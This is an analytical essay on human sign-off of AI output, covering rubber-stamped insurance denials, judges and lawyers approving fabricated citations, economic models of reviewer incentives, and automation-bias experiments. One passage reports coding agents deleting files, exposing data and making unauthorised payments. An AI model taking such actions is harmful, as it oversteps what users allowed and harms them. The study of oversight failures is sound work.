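# Human sign-off on AI output when the reviewer pays nothing for missed errors

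## What the final reviewer does and what a missed error costs them

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. A lawyer signs a brief that a chatbot helped draft. A doctor at an insurance company signs denials that an algorithm proposed. A programmer clicks "allow" before a coding agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, can run a command. Governments have begun to require such a reviewer by law, as the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) describes for the European Union's AI Act.

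The final reviewer is the person whose approval lets the output take effect. Sign-off is that approval, whether given by a signature, a click or a filed document. Much of the literature uses the phrase "human in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for someone who approves each decision, and distinguishes this role from monitoring the system and stepping in on exceptions, and from only setting its objectives and reviewing its overall performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control of the three but is the slowest, and it tends to become rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

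### A sign-off from start to finish

The American health insurer Cigna is an unusually well documented example because ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed its internal records. Cigna's system, PXDX (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is older and much simpler than a language model. It checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness, and flags mismatches for denial. A proposed denial then goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If the director signs the denial, the patient receives the bill. Former employees said that the medical directors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

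Over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. The same claims would have taken 20,000 hours at four minutes each, the time that Cigna's dashboards allotted to a request for advance approval of treatment. The executive who developed the system said that most of these claims were for a few hundred dollars and that a denial cost about as much to process when it passed through a nurse and a doctor, so Cigna had previously just paid them. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

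One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, for a $350 blood test that Cigna considered medically unnecessary. The test had found a vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

In that case the algorithm proposed a wrong answer and the doctor approved it, so it was a missed error. If the algorithm had correctly flagged a needless test and the doctor had refused or delayed the denial, that would have been a false alarm. Both terms refer to the algorithm's output, not the patient's claim, so in a system that approves payments, a missed error would be a wrongful payment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this monitoring as signal detection, the problem of picking out a faint signal from noise. A reviewer who stops outputs more readily will usually catch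 more errors but also raise more false alarms. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, and checking effort is the time and attention the reviewer spends testing outputs.

A reviewer's stake is what they personally lose if a missed error comes to light, whether money, a job, a licence, reputation or, in a cockpit, life. ProPublica reported no consequence for the doctor who signed van Terheyden's denial. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) uses the account of another Cigna doctor, Debby Day, to show how checking can put a reviewer's job at risk. Day reviewed recommendations from nurses rather than from an algorithm, but her role as signer was the same. She found a newborn's request filed under the mother's name. In another case, a nurse had judged a neck scan unnecessary for a hip injury, but the nurse had recorded the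 wrong body part. Day was also slow, and in October 2020 Cigna put her on a plan that required a productivity score of at least 70%, with dismissal as a possible result. She said that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them. Cigna denied that it ties doctors' pay to denials or speed, and described Day as a disgruntled former employee.

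If Day's account is right, her delays were measured and her colleagues' missed errors were not. This is a sanction asymmetry, a difference between the reviewer's penalty for a missed error and the penalty for a false alarm or a delay. It can run in either direction. A signer who faces ruin for one bad approval and no penalty for delay has a strong incentive to stop too much.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that it leads people to accept suggestions "even when they are wrong". This can happen even when the reviewer has a great deal to lose from a missed error.

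### Where the stake disappears

A penalty in a rulebook weighs on the reviewer only at a discount. Somebody has to discover the error, trace it to the person who approved it, and then decide to punish. The chance that the first two happen is the tracing probability, so roughly:

expected loss from a missed error = tracing probability × chance of punishment × size of the penalty

Suppose the fine for a missed error is $5,000, the chance that the error is traced to the reviewer is one in twenty, and the chance that a traced error is punished is one in two. The expected fine is then $125. An hour of checking could easily cost a busy professional more than that in time.

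**The error never comes to light.** Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. Patients with a good case probably appeal somewhat more often, but most wrongful denials would still go undiscovered. Courts have the same problem. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed phrases to a state law that did not contain them. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers flagged the errors two days later. Senator Chuck Grassley feared that with a poor or unrepresented party "the truth may never have come to light", according to the text of his speech in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

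**Nobody connects the error to the reviewer.** ProPublica later investigated psychiatrists who review mental health claims for insurers. It found that some denial letters name no doctor, that several doctors usually weigh in on one case, and that nobody publicly tracks how often each doctor denies claims. Offices that mix human and machine work have a similar problem. According to *HAIF* (2026), a framework for such teams, people reviewing a failure cannot identify who owned the faulty output, and staff learn to avoid blame instead of learning from the mistake.

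**A reviewer may face no sanction even when everyone knows who approved the error.** Judge Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which then reached the docket by mistake without the usual review. In October 2026 the appeals court gave the case to another judge and imposed no sanction. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered* (2026) reports that a federal court held in *Phillips v. Parlade* that judicial immunity bars a lawsuit even if the judge relied entirely on AI, though appeals and state disciplinary proceedings remain available. Embarrassment may partly substitute for a penalty. After Grassley's inquiry, Wingate began requiring a second independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every cited case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

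Insurance doctors are similarly protected, because American law generally does not count their denials as the practice of medicine, so patients cannot sue them for malpractice. In 2014 a federal appeals court found a "striking lack of care" by three psychiatrists who had reviewed one woman's case. Less than a year later, the lawyer who won the case saw one of the three cited in a new client's denial letter. Insurance doctors can sometimes face consequences. Rice reported in the trade magazine *Medical Economics* that a Missouri ruling lets the state medical board discipline health-plan doctors for such denials, and the US Department of Labor told ProPublica that one of its investigations had led to a doctor's removal.

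When several people pass along the same error, the consequences can fall on them unevenly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes a dispute in which a man sought shared custody of the family dog. His ex-wife's lawyer cited two cases that did not exist. His own lawyer copied them, unchecked, into a proposed order, and a court commissioner signed it. One of the fake cases came from an article on Reddit, and the ex-wife's lawyer conceded that AI tools may have supplied false details that she added later. The appeals court fined the ex-wife's lawyer $5,000 and reported her to the state bar. It agreed that the lower court had erred in relying on fictional cases, but it upheld the order against the man because his own lawyer had drafted it. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake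 AI case citations* (2026) reports that the commissioner is now a Superior Court judge and that the appeals panel warned that judges must verify authorities before they sign.

### Who loses what, by setting

Lawyers probably face the most visible penalties of anyone who signs off on AI output at a desk. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led to sanctions that ended the case and an order to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Clients suffer as well. Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a petition over invented citations (Buckley, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*). In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction was fined for filing testimony that ChatGPT had made up (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer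 for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

Developers are in a different position because the errors they miss often harm their own machines. Mitchell and colleagues list deleted files, exposed private data and unauthorised payments among the harms that agents have caused or could cause. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

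The losses in the table are possible ones. How often they actually fall on anyone is a separate matter.

| Setting | Who signs | Who is harmed by a miss | What the signer can lose | What checking or objecting costs the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Lawyer | Client, opposing party | Fines, costs, the case, bar discipline | Hours of work, pressure on deadlines |
| Court order | Judge | The parties | Reputation, the case, possible discipline; no civil damages | Time taken from other cases |
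| Medical scan | Radiologist | Patient | Malpractice claim, licence, reputation | Slower reading, extra follow-up tests |
| Insurance claim | Insurer's doctor | Patient | Usually little; discipline in some states | Lower productivity score, possibly the job |
| Public benefits | Caseworker | Claimant | Internal discipline, reputation | Backlog, friction with supervisors |
| Agent's command | Developer | Developer, employer, users | Own files, repair time, reputation | An interruption at every prompt |
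| Training data | Data labeller | Model's developer, later users | Pay for rejected work, access to jobs | Unpaid time where pay is per item |
| Military strike | Officer | Civilians, friendly forces | Command, career, prosecution | Delay, a lost target, friction with superiors |

In most of these settings, someone other than the signer suffers the harm, so the signer has a stake only because a court, an employer or a licensing board has created one. That stake can shrink to nothing while the harm stays just as large. The last column also differs from the loss column because the signer has to do the work of checking immediately and every time, while any loss comes later.

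An objection also burdens the institution, not only the signer. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial from substantive review and makes substantive review depend partly on whether the institution is willing to accept the consequences of an override. An agency that wants its backlog cleared may be unwilling to accept them.

### No reason to look, no time to look, no way to see it

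A reviewer with little at stake may miss an error because they have no reason to look for it. But reviewers may also miss errors because they have no time to look or could not see them even with care. These causes call for different remedies.

Penalties act on the reviewer's motive to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming an agent's code change as a cost-benefit decision by the reviewer, and cites experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes the related point that public officials' ability to detect errors erodes most when the burden of questioning the system outweighs the apparent value of an independent check.

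Whether reviewers have enough time depends mostly on how much they must review. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), review becomes nominal once the material persistently exceeds what the reviewers can handle, and generative AI makes material very easy to produce. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose AI can deliver the promised degree of automation only to the extent that people relax their oversight, since an officer who redoes the whole analysis saves no work. Courts do consider the excuse that a reviewer had too little time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had said that he received the filing at the last minute, but had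 accepted responsibility.

Ability means having the evidence, the skill and the power to intervene. One of the psychiatrists in ProPublica's investigation acknowledged under oath that she had not seen a patient's full records, because the insurer had not sent them. Skill is scarce because, as *HAIF* points out, organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, who are the same people needed to find a mistake in fluent, confident prose. Punishing a reviewer for an error that nobody in that position could have found makes the reviewer what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", which absorbs the blame without having had the control.

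The three are not entirely separate. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on the oversight of drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Taking away a reviewer's power to act may therefore also weaken the motive to look. Motive does not guarantee attention, either. The pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021, had their own lives at stake, but according to the JOLT Digest, they failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) allows for such cases by making self-control a separate condition, alongside causal power, access to the relevant knowledge and fitting intentions.

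Real workplaces tend to combine these conditions. Cigna's doctors had no patient file, about a second per case and no evident penalty for a wrongful denial. Any one of these could explain the misses, so their record cannot show whether a fine would have changed anything. Finding out requires changing one condition at a time, such as raising the reward for a catch without allowing more time, or allowing more time without raising the reward. Errors that reviewers still miss in both tests are probably ones they could not see. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends a test of this general kind for what it calls "fictional human oversight", and would have organisations establish whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. The list is sensible, but it does not include any penalty for a reviewer who doesn't look.

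That omission raises the question of whether reviewers stand to lose enough from a missed error to make checking worthwhile, given that the error may never be found, traced to them or punished. A second question is who should have the duty to check. It could stay with whoever has the authority to sign, or it could go to someone who gains by finding the error, like the state's lawyers in Mississippi, who had a case to win when they caught the false order.

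## Economic models of how much a reviewer will check

The simplest economic model reduces the question of whether a reviewer has enough at stake to one condition. A reviewer who cares only about their own costs checks an output if

AI error rate × chance that the check catches the error × tracing probability × sanction > cost of the check

For simplicity, the condition assumes that punishment always follows tracing.

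Suppose that an AI system gets 2% of its outputs wrong, and that a check takes $10 of the reviewer's time and catches 60% of errors. One missed error in twenty is traced to the reviewer, who then pays $10,000. On average, a check saves the reviewer 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $6, which is less than the $10 it costs, so the reviewer skips it.

Suppose also that each missed error does $50,000 of harm to other people. That harm occurs whether or not anyone traces the error, so the calculation doesn't include the tracing probability, and a check prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $600 of harm on average. Skipping the check leaves the reviewer $4 better off and other people $600 worse off.

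This reviewer checks only if the sanction exceeds $10 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.05), or about $16,700. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, the threshold rises to about $167,000, even though a check still prevents $60 of harm for $10. Better tracing can replace a heavier sanction. With the sanction fixed at $10,000, the reviewer starts to check at a tracing probability of about 8% when the error rate is 2%, and about 83% when it is 0.2%. Below an error rate of roughly 0.17%, the reviewer doesn't check even if every missed error is certain to be traced.

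The sanction would have to be $50,000 ÷ 0.05, or $1 million, for the reviewer to weigh the harm at its full value. Few reviewers could pay that, which is one reason to consider sanctioning the operator or developer instead.

### When stopping an output also costs something

So far, false alarms have cost the reviewer nothing. Suppose instead that a reviewer who checks holds up 5% of correct outputs by mistake, and that each false alarm costs them $100 in lost productivity and friction with a supervisor. This adds about $5 to the cost of each check and raises the sanction needed from $16,700 to about $24,800. The $100 doesn't need to be discounted for the chance that a false alarm is never traced to the reviewer, because a supervisor can see a delay as soon as it happens.

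The asymmetry also changes what reviewers do with their doubts. A reviewer who has looked at an output and puts the chance of an error at r does better to stop it if

r × tracing probability × sanction > (1 − r) × cost of a false alarm

If 5% of missed errors are traced to the reviewer and each traced error brings a $10,000 sanction, a missed error costs the reviewer $500 on average. If a false alarm costs the reviewer $100, the reviewer stops any output that seems at least 17% likely to be wrong. If false alarms threaten the reviewer's job and cost the equivalent of $2,000, the reviewer stops an output only when at least 80% sure that it is wrong. If a missed error causes $50,000 of harm to society and a false alarm causes a $100 delay, stopping an output would be better for society once it is about 0.2% likely to be wrong.

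A heavier sanction lowers the reviewer's threshold again, but one that is too heavy can lead the reviewer to block everything unread. If each false alarm costs the reviewer $100 and the AI is wrong 2% of the time, checking is the reviewer's best choice only for sanctions between about $25,000 and $208,000. Above that range, blocking every output and paying for the false alarms costs less than checking carefully and facing sanctions for the 40% of errors that a check misses.

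If a false alarm cost the reviewer less than about $19, no sanction for missed errors would make checking the best choice. As the sanction rose, the reviewer would go straight from approving everything unread to blocking everything unread. An employer who wants reviewers to read the output therefore has to make false alarms cost them something too.

| | AI wrong 2% of the time | AI wrong 0.2% of the time |
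|---|---|---|
| What a check saves the reviewer, with a $10,000 sanction | $6 | $0.60 |
| Harm that a check prevents | $600 | $60 |
| Sanction at which checking starts to pay | $16,700 | $167,000 |
| The same, if each false alarm costs the reviewer $100 | $24,800 | $250,000 |
| Sanction above which the reviewer blocks everything unread, with false alarms at $100 | $208,000 | $2.1 million |

### The human-AI contracting paradox

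Employers more often motivate people with pay than with fines of this size, but pay has the same problem and is more expensive. As AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to motivate people to watch it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper.

If the employer in the example above pays a bonus for every correct output, a reviewer who approves everything unread collects the bonus 98% of the time. A check raises the chance of a correct output by only 1.2 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $833 to justify $10 of effort. No sensible employer would pay $833 per output to prevent $600 of harm, so the check does not happen, even though it would prevent harm worth sixty times its cost. When the AI is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the bonus must be at least $8,333.

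According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm in this position may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged. In an earlier model by Athey, Bryan and Gans, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an organisation that wants a person to put effort into learning which choice is best similarly invests less in the AI's reliability, and is more likely to give that person the authority to decide. Authority itself motivates effort in that model, which is an argument for leaving the decision with the person who has to do the checking.

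Choosing a worse AI to keep reviewers alert can let more errors through. In the example, the weaker system makes 20 errors per thousand outputs, and a reviewer who checks every output still misses 8. The better system lets through 2 with no review. The weaker system does less harm only if checks catch more than 90% of its errors, or if its errors are less damaging. The paradox concerns worthwhile checks that reviewers don't make. It does not imply that total harm rises as AI improves.

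*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a worker who divides limited capacity among projects. When the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, the joint performance of worker and AI improves as the AI scales up, even though the worker puts less effort into each project. When the worker overrates the AI, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a larger AI makes joint performance worse.

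Bastani and Cachon also suggest that firms can make vigilance cheaper by using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose all the errors of the 2% system fall in one recognisable tenth of its outputs. The error rate there is 20%, so a check saves the reviewer $60 on average and costs $10. With the same stake as before, the reviewer now checks that tenth and can safely ignore the rest. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls judging when to step in a "third skill", separate from reviewing and fixing AI output, and says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

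### What happens to pay as errors become rare

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, an employer gives tasks to a worker who sees the AI's answer first. The AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e), and finds and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses it, so

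accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer cannot see the worker's effort and pays according to which final answers are correct. The worker chooses the effort e that maximises the expected value they get from the pay, μ(pay), minus the cost of that effort, c(e).

The assumptions are fairly standard. Each extra unit of effort is at least as burdensome for the worker as the last and uncovers no more errors. An extra dollar is never worth more to the worker than the dollar before it. The worker knows the payment rule, the AI's error rate and how effort turns into corrections. The two assumptions that matter more for a final reviewer are that full effort finds every error and that pay can never be negative, so the employer cannot fine anyone.

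Their first theorem covers pay that rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, for a worker who is indifferent to risk. To keep effort above any fixed positive level, the employer's expected payment per task must be at least

C/p

where C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. If the error rate halves, this minimum doubles. Effort changes the final answer only when the AI is wrong, so its reward shrinks in proportion to p, and the bonus must grow to make up for it. The employer meanwhile pays that bonus on nearly every task, because the AI is nearly always right.

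Spot checks do not reduce the amount an employer spends on bonuses on average. An employer who tests one output in twenty can pay a bonus only on those outputs, but each bonus has to be twenty times as large.

Their second theorem covers every rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more correct answers, including thresholds, prizes and comparisons between workers. Expected pay must be at least

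μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

where μ⁻¹ converts the worker's satisfaction back into money. This still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but far more slowly. For a worker indifferent to risk, a fall in the error rate from 2% to 0.2% multiplies the first minimum by ten and raises the second by only about 60%.

The second theorem is also narrower than "any rule" suggests, because its proof requires a single rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who changes the rule as the AI improves can pay much less. In the running example, suppose the employer pays a bonus only for a batch of 50 outputs with no errors. A diligent reviewer produces a clean batch 67% of the time and an idle one 36% of the time, so a bonus of about $1,640 makes it worth checking all 50. The bonus averages $22 per output, instead of more than $800. When the error rate falls to 0.2%, the employer can sustain the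 same effort with a batch of 500, again for about $22 per output.

This scheme has practical problems. Somebody has to find out whether all 500 outputs were right, and a third of diligent reviewers would lose a bonus of about $16,500 through bad luck. Reviewers who dislike risk would want more money to accept that.

### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

Paying for accuracy is expensive because the reviewer is paid for the AI's good work as well as their own. Yin and colleagues propose a bonus that an idle reviewer cannot earn. With probability ρ, the employer shows the reviewer a wrong AI answer to a task whose correct answer the employer already knows. If the reviewer corrects this planted error, the employer pays a bonus b. The reviewer does not know which tasks contain planted errors, so they have to treat every task as if it might.

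The worker then raises effort until the extra reward from a little more of it equals the extra cost:

ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and c′(e) is the added burden of that effort. The condition does not depend on the AI's natural error rate, so the incentive remains however good the AI becomes.

As an example, suppose the chance of catching an error equals the worker's effort, so q(e) = e, effort costs e²/2, and the worker values money at face value. The condition then reduces to e = ρ × b. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each one caught, the worker chooses an effort of 0.5 and catches half of all errors, real and planted. Increasing the bonus to 16 raises the catch rate to 80%. The average bonus payment per task rises from 0.25 to 0.64, and each further gain of the same size costs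 the employer more than the last.

The same idea works in the dollar example. If 5% of outputs contain planted errors and the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each one, a bonus of about $333 per catch is enough to justify a $10 check. The employer pays the bonus on 3% of outputs, which averages $10 per output, the same as the cost of the reviewer's effort. The employer also has to pay for preparing the planted errors.

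| What the employer pays for | Bonus at 2% errors | Average cost per output | Bonus at 0.2% errors | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct output | $833 | $827 | $8,333 | $8,327 |
| Each batch without an error (50 or 500 outputs) | $1,640 | $22 | $16,500 | $22 |
| Each real error caught | $833 | $10 | $8,333 | $10 |
| Each planted error caught | $333 | $10 | $333 | $10 |

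A bounty for catching real errors costs as little on average as a bonus for catching planted ones. Neither theorem applies to it, because the payment depends on whether the AI's draft was wrong, and not only on whether the final answer was right. But the reviewer waits a long time between rewards. At an error rate of 0.2%, a diligent reviewer earns a bounty about once every 830 checks, compared with a bonus about once every 33 checks when errors are planted. The bounty suits someone with a large stake in a single case, such as the Mississippi lawyers who caught the false court order, better than someone who clears hundreds of routine items a day.

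Planted errors work only if reviewers cannot recognise them before checking the output. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look like any other output, or altering correct outputs, which is easier to do in bulk but may leave a pattern. If reviewers can partly guess which outputs are plants, how much they check ordinary outputs depends on how likely they think those are to be plants. If they can tell perfectly, they check only the plants.

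Yin and colleagues also tested the scheme on estimating a quantity from AI-labelled data, such as public approval of post-election messages. To reach the same precision, it needed a budget about 80% smaller on survey data and about 70% smaller on protein data than methods that ignore the worker's incentives. The scheme still performed better when workers responded to the bonus only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. The workers in all these tests were simulated and chose their effort by formula, so the savings depend on real reviewers responding to bonuses roughly as the model assumes.

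### When the reviewer can also choose whether to use the AI

In the models described so far, the AI produces the draft. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) lets the worker choose whether to do the task by hand or give it to the AI and, if the AI does it, how hard to check the result. The model also includes the cost of repairing errors the worker finds.

That repair cost changes the checking condition. In their model, the worker starts to check only if

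AI error rate × (stake × chance of getting the redone task right − cost of redoing it) × chance of detection from a little effort > cost of that effort

The stake is the worker's gain from success plus their loss from failure. If redoing the task costs more than the stake justifies, the worker is better off not checking, even when checking is free. In the dollar example, a missed error costs the reviewer $500 on average, so a reviewer who would have to spend $600 worth of time redoing a faulty brief is better off not knowing it is faulty.

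Workers in this model do everything by hand, delegate everything to the AI and check it, or delegate everything and check nothing. They rarely mix these approaches, because the value of delegating changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all. A tiny change in the AI or in the worker's skill can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour.

With the paper's default values, a worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. Working by hand succeeds 75% of the time and takes 1.5 off the payoff, so it is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.5 = 3.0. Unchecked delegation to an AI that succeeds 60% of the time takes nothing off the payoff and is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the worker carries on by hand. If the AI improves to 65%, unchecked delegation becomes worth 3.1. A worker who checks too poorly to benefit from checking then delegates everything,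 so the AI's improvement lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%.

The worker in this example is unbiased and judges the AI correctly. The loss arises because the employer has more at stake in success than the worker does. A worker who is good at finding errors would delegate to the AI and check its output, and the employer could gain. The same AI can therefore widen the gap between the two workers.

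Huang and colleagues also apply the model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% when using AI. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. Using AI cut reading time by about a third. Under the model, the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. With so few cases, the analysis illustrates how to fit the model, as Huang and colleagues also say.

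Raising the worker's reward for success has uneven effects, because workers differ so much in how well they can check. Rewarding the checking itself works more reliably in the model, if the employer can observe it. A log of which documents the reviewer opened could serve as evidence, though people can open a file without reading it.

### Why employers may stop paying for careful work

An employer who finds careful checking too expensive can also redesign the job so that nobody expects it. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can choose high effort, which always produces a good result, or low effort, which produces one only some of the time. The firm sees the result but not the effort, and wages cannot be negative. It follows that the wage for a good result must be at least

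(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) ÷ chance that low effort fails

Their central assumption is that AI makes adequate work easier by more than it makes careful work easier, which widens the gap in the numerator. They note that results would be similar if AI instead made low effort more likely to succeed. That would shrink the denominator, much as a falling error rate does in the checking condition.

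Suppose that careful work costs the worker $100, that adequate work costs $60 and fails one time in five, and that a good result is worth $1,000 to the firm. The firm must pay $200 to get careful work, which leaves it $800. Adequate work would leave it 0.8 × $1,000 − $60 = $740, so it pays for careful work. AI then cuts the cost of careful work to $90 and the cost of adequate work to $20. Even so, the wage needed to get careful work rises to $350, which leaves the firm $650. Adequate work now leaves it $780, so the firm switches to adequate work.

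The worker's pay used to exceed the cost of their effort by $100 and now only covers it. The firm's profit has also fallen, from $800 to $780. The firm might prefer that nobody used the AI, but Fahn and colleagues point out that workers who can adopt it on their own will do so even when both sides are worse off as a result. They call the careful, well-paid role a good job and its replacement a bad job. In sign-off, the bad job would be reviewing for a low wage, with a high quota and no expectation of finding anything.

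In a plain-language essay, Fahn and Li sum this up as "AI lowers the cost of production, but it raises the cost of motivation". Employers see documents and slides, but checking them is slow and largely invisible. Fahn and Li cite Deloitte Australia, which agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent papers. They recommend making the discovery of subtle errors a path to promotion, which resembles the bounty for real errors.

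*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It predicts that as automated work becomes abundant, economic returns will move to verification and accountability. Both views could be right if those returns go to people who can prove they checked. A reviewer whose checking leaves no visible trace would then earn little from it.

### Conscience, fatigue and errors nobody can see

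Most of these models assume that a reviewer weighs only money against effort. Many reviewers also care about the person an error would harm, and unlike a fine, this concern works even if nobody ever traces the error. In the first example, checking was worth $4 too little to the reviewer to justify the effort. A reviewer who would give up about $333 to spare a stranger a $50,000 loss would make up that difference. But concern about outcomes, like a fine, gives a reviewer less reason to check as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.2%, the same reviewer would have to be willing to give up about $7,800 to spare the stranger that loss.

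Professional pride may last longer, because someone who takes satisfaction in doing the job properly gets it from checking, whether or not there is an error to find. In the model, this satisfaction offsets some of the effort of checking, and it does not shrink as the AI improves. Habit works similarly, because a lawyer who opens every cited case does not calculate whether each one is worth checking. According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That seems more convincing for a norm of preventing harm than for a norm of always opening the file, although even a strong habit could fade after years without finding an error.

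Fatigue raises the sanction needed by making checks more costly and less effective. If the last hour of a shift doubles the cost of a check and halves the chance of catching an error, the sanction needed rises fourfold, from $16,700 to about $67,000. Shortening the shift could be cheaper for the employer. Huang and colleagues find that a limit on the worker's time and attention can make thorough checking impossible whatever the incentives.

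The less able a reviewer is to find errors, the larger the sanction must be. If a check catches 6% of errors instead of 60%, the necessary sanction rises tenfold, and if it catches none, no sanction is large enough. Yin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a reviewer who makes full effort finds every error. In practice, the ability to find errors may depend on the AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models skill as something that people gain from working through the AI's failures and lose through disuse. When the AI is more reliable, people have fewer failures to learn from, so they must do a larger share of cases themselves to keep their skill. In the model, that share is more than 90% for radiologists.

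Reviewers may also be wrong about how often the AI fails. A reviewer who believes that a 2% error rate is 0.2% will need a sanction of $167,000 instead of $16,700. Telling the reviewer the true rate would be much cheaper. Qi and Wang find that correcting such beliefs is especially valuable when workers overrate the AI.

In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as a cost-benefit model would predict. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. A reviewer can therefore check too little and still overrule the AI too often.

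## Laboratory experiments that gave reviewers something to lose or gain

The economic models assume that people check more when they stand to lose more from a missed error. Psychologists began testing this in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and other researchers have since tested it by offering cash to online workers. The results conflict. People in a flight simulator made fewer automation errors when they had to justify themselves, but a similar demand made no significant difference to professional pilots. A cash prize did not make online workers better at checking figures that they thought an AI had extracted.

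### Having to justify oneself

The early experiments used accountability instead of money. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) defines accountability as being prepared to explain one's actions to others, and distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation, so a reviewer can be responsible for an approval that nobody ever asks them to explain.

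Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a flight task in which students had little at stake. The 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button at each of 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response, but it overlooked six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six overlooked events, while those without it missed 0.2. The aided students also obeyed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35% of them.

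The correct readings were on the same screen, and the researchers had told the students with the aid that the other instruments were always right. These students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain the misses well. The aid also raised their overall performance from 84 correct responses to 89, so they had some reason to rely on it.

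Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people in a simulated cockpit were less prone to automation bias if they "perceived themselves as accountable" for their accuracy or performance. That wording doesn't establish that accountability caused the difference, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

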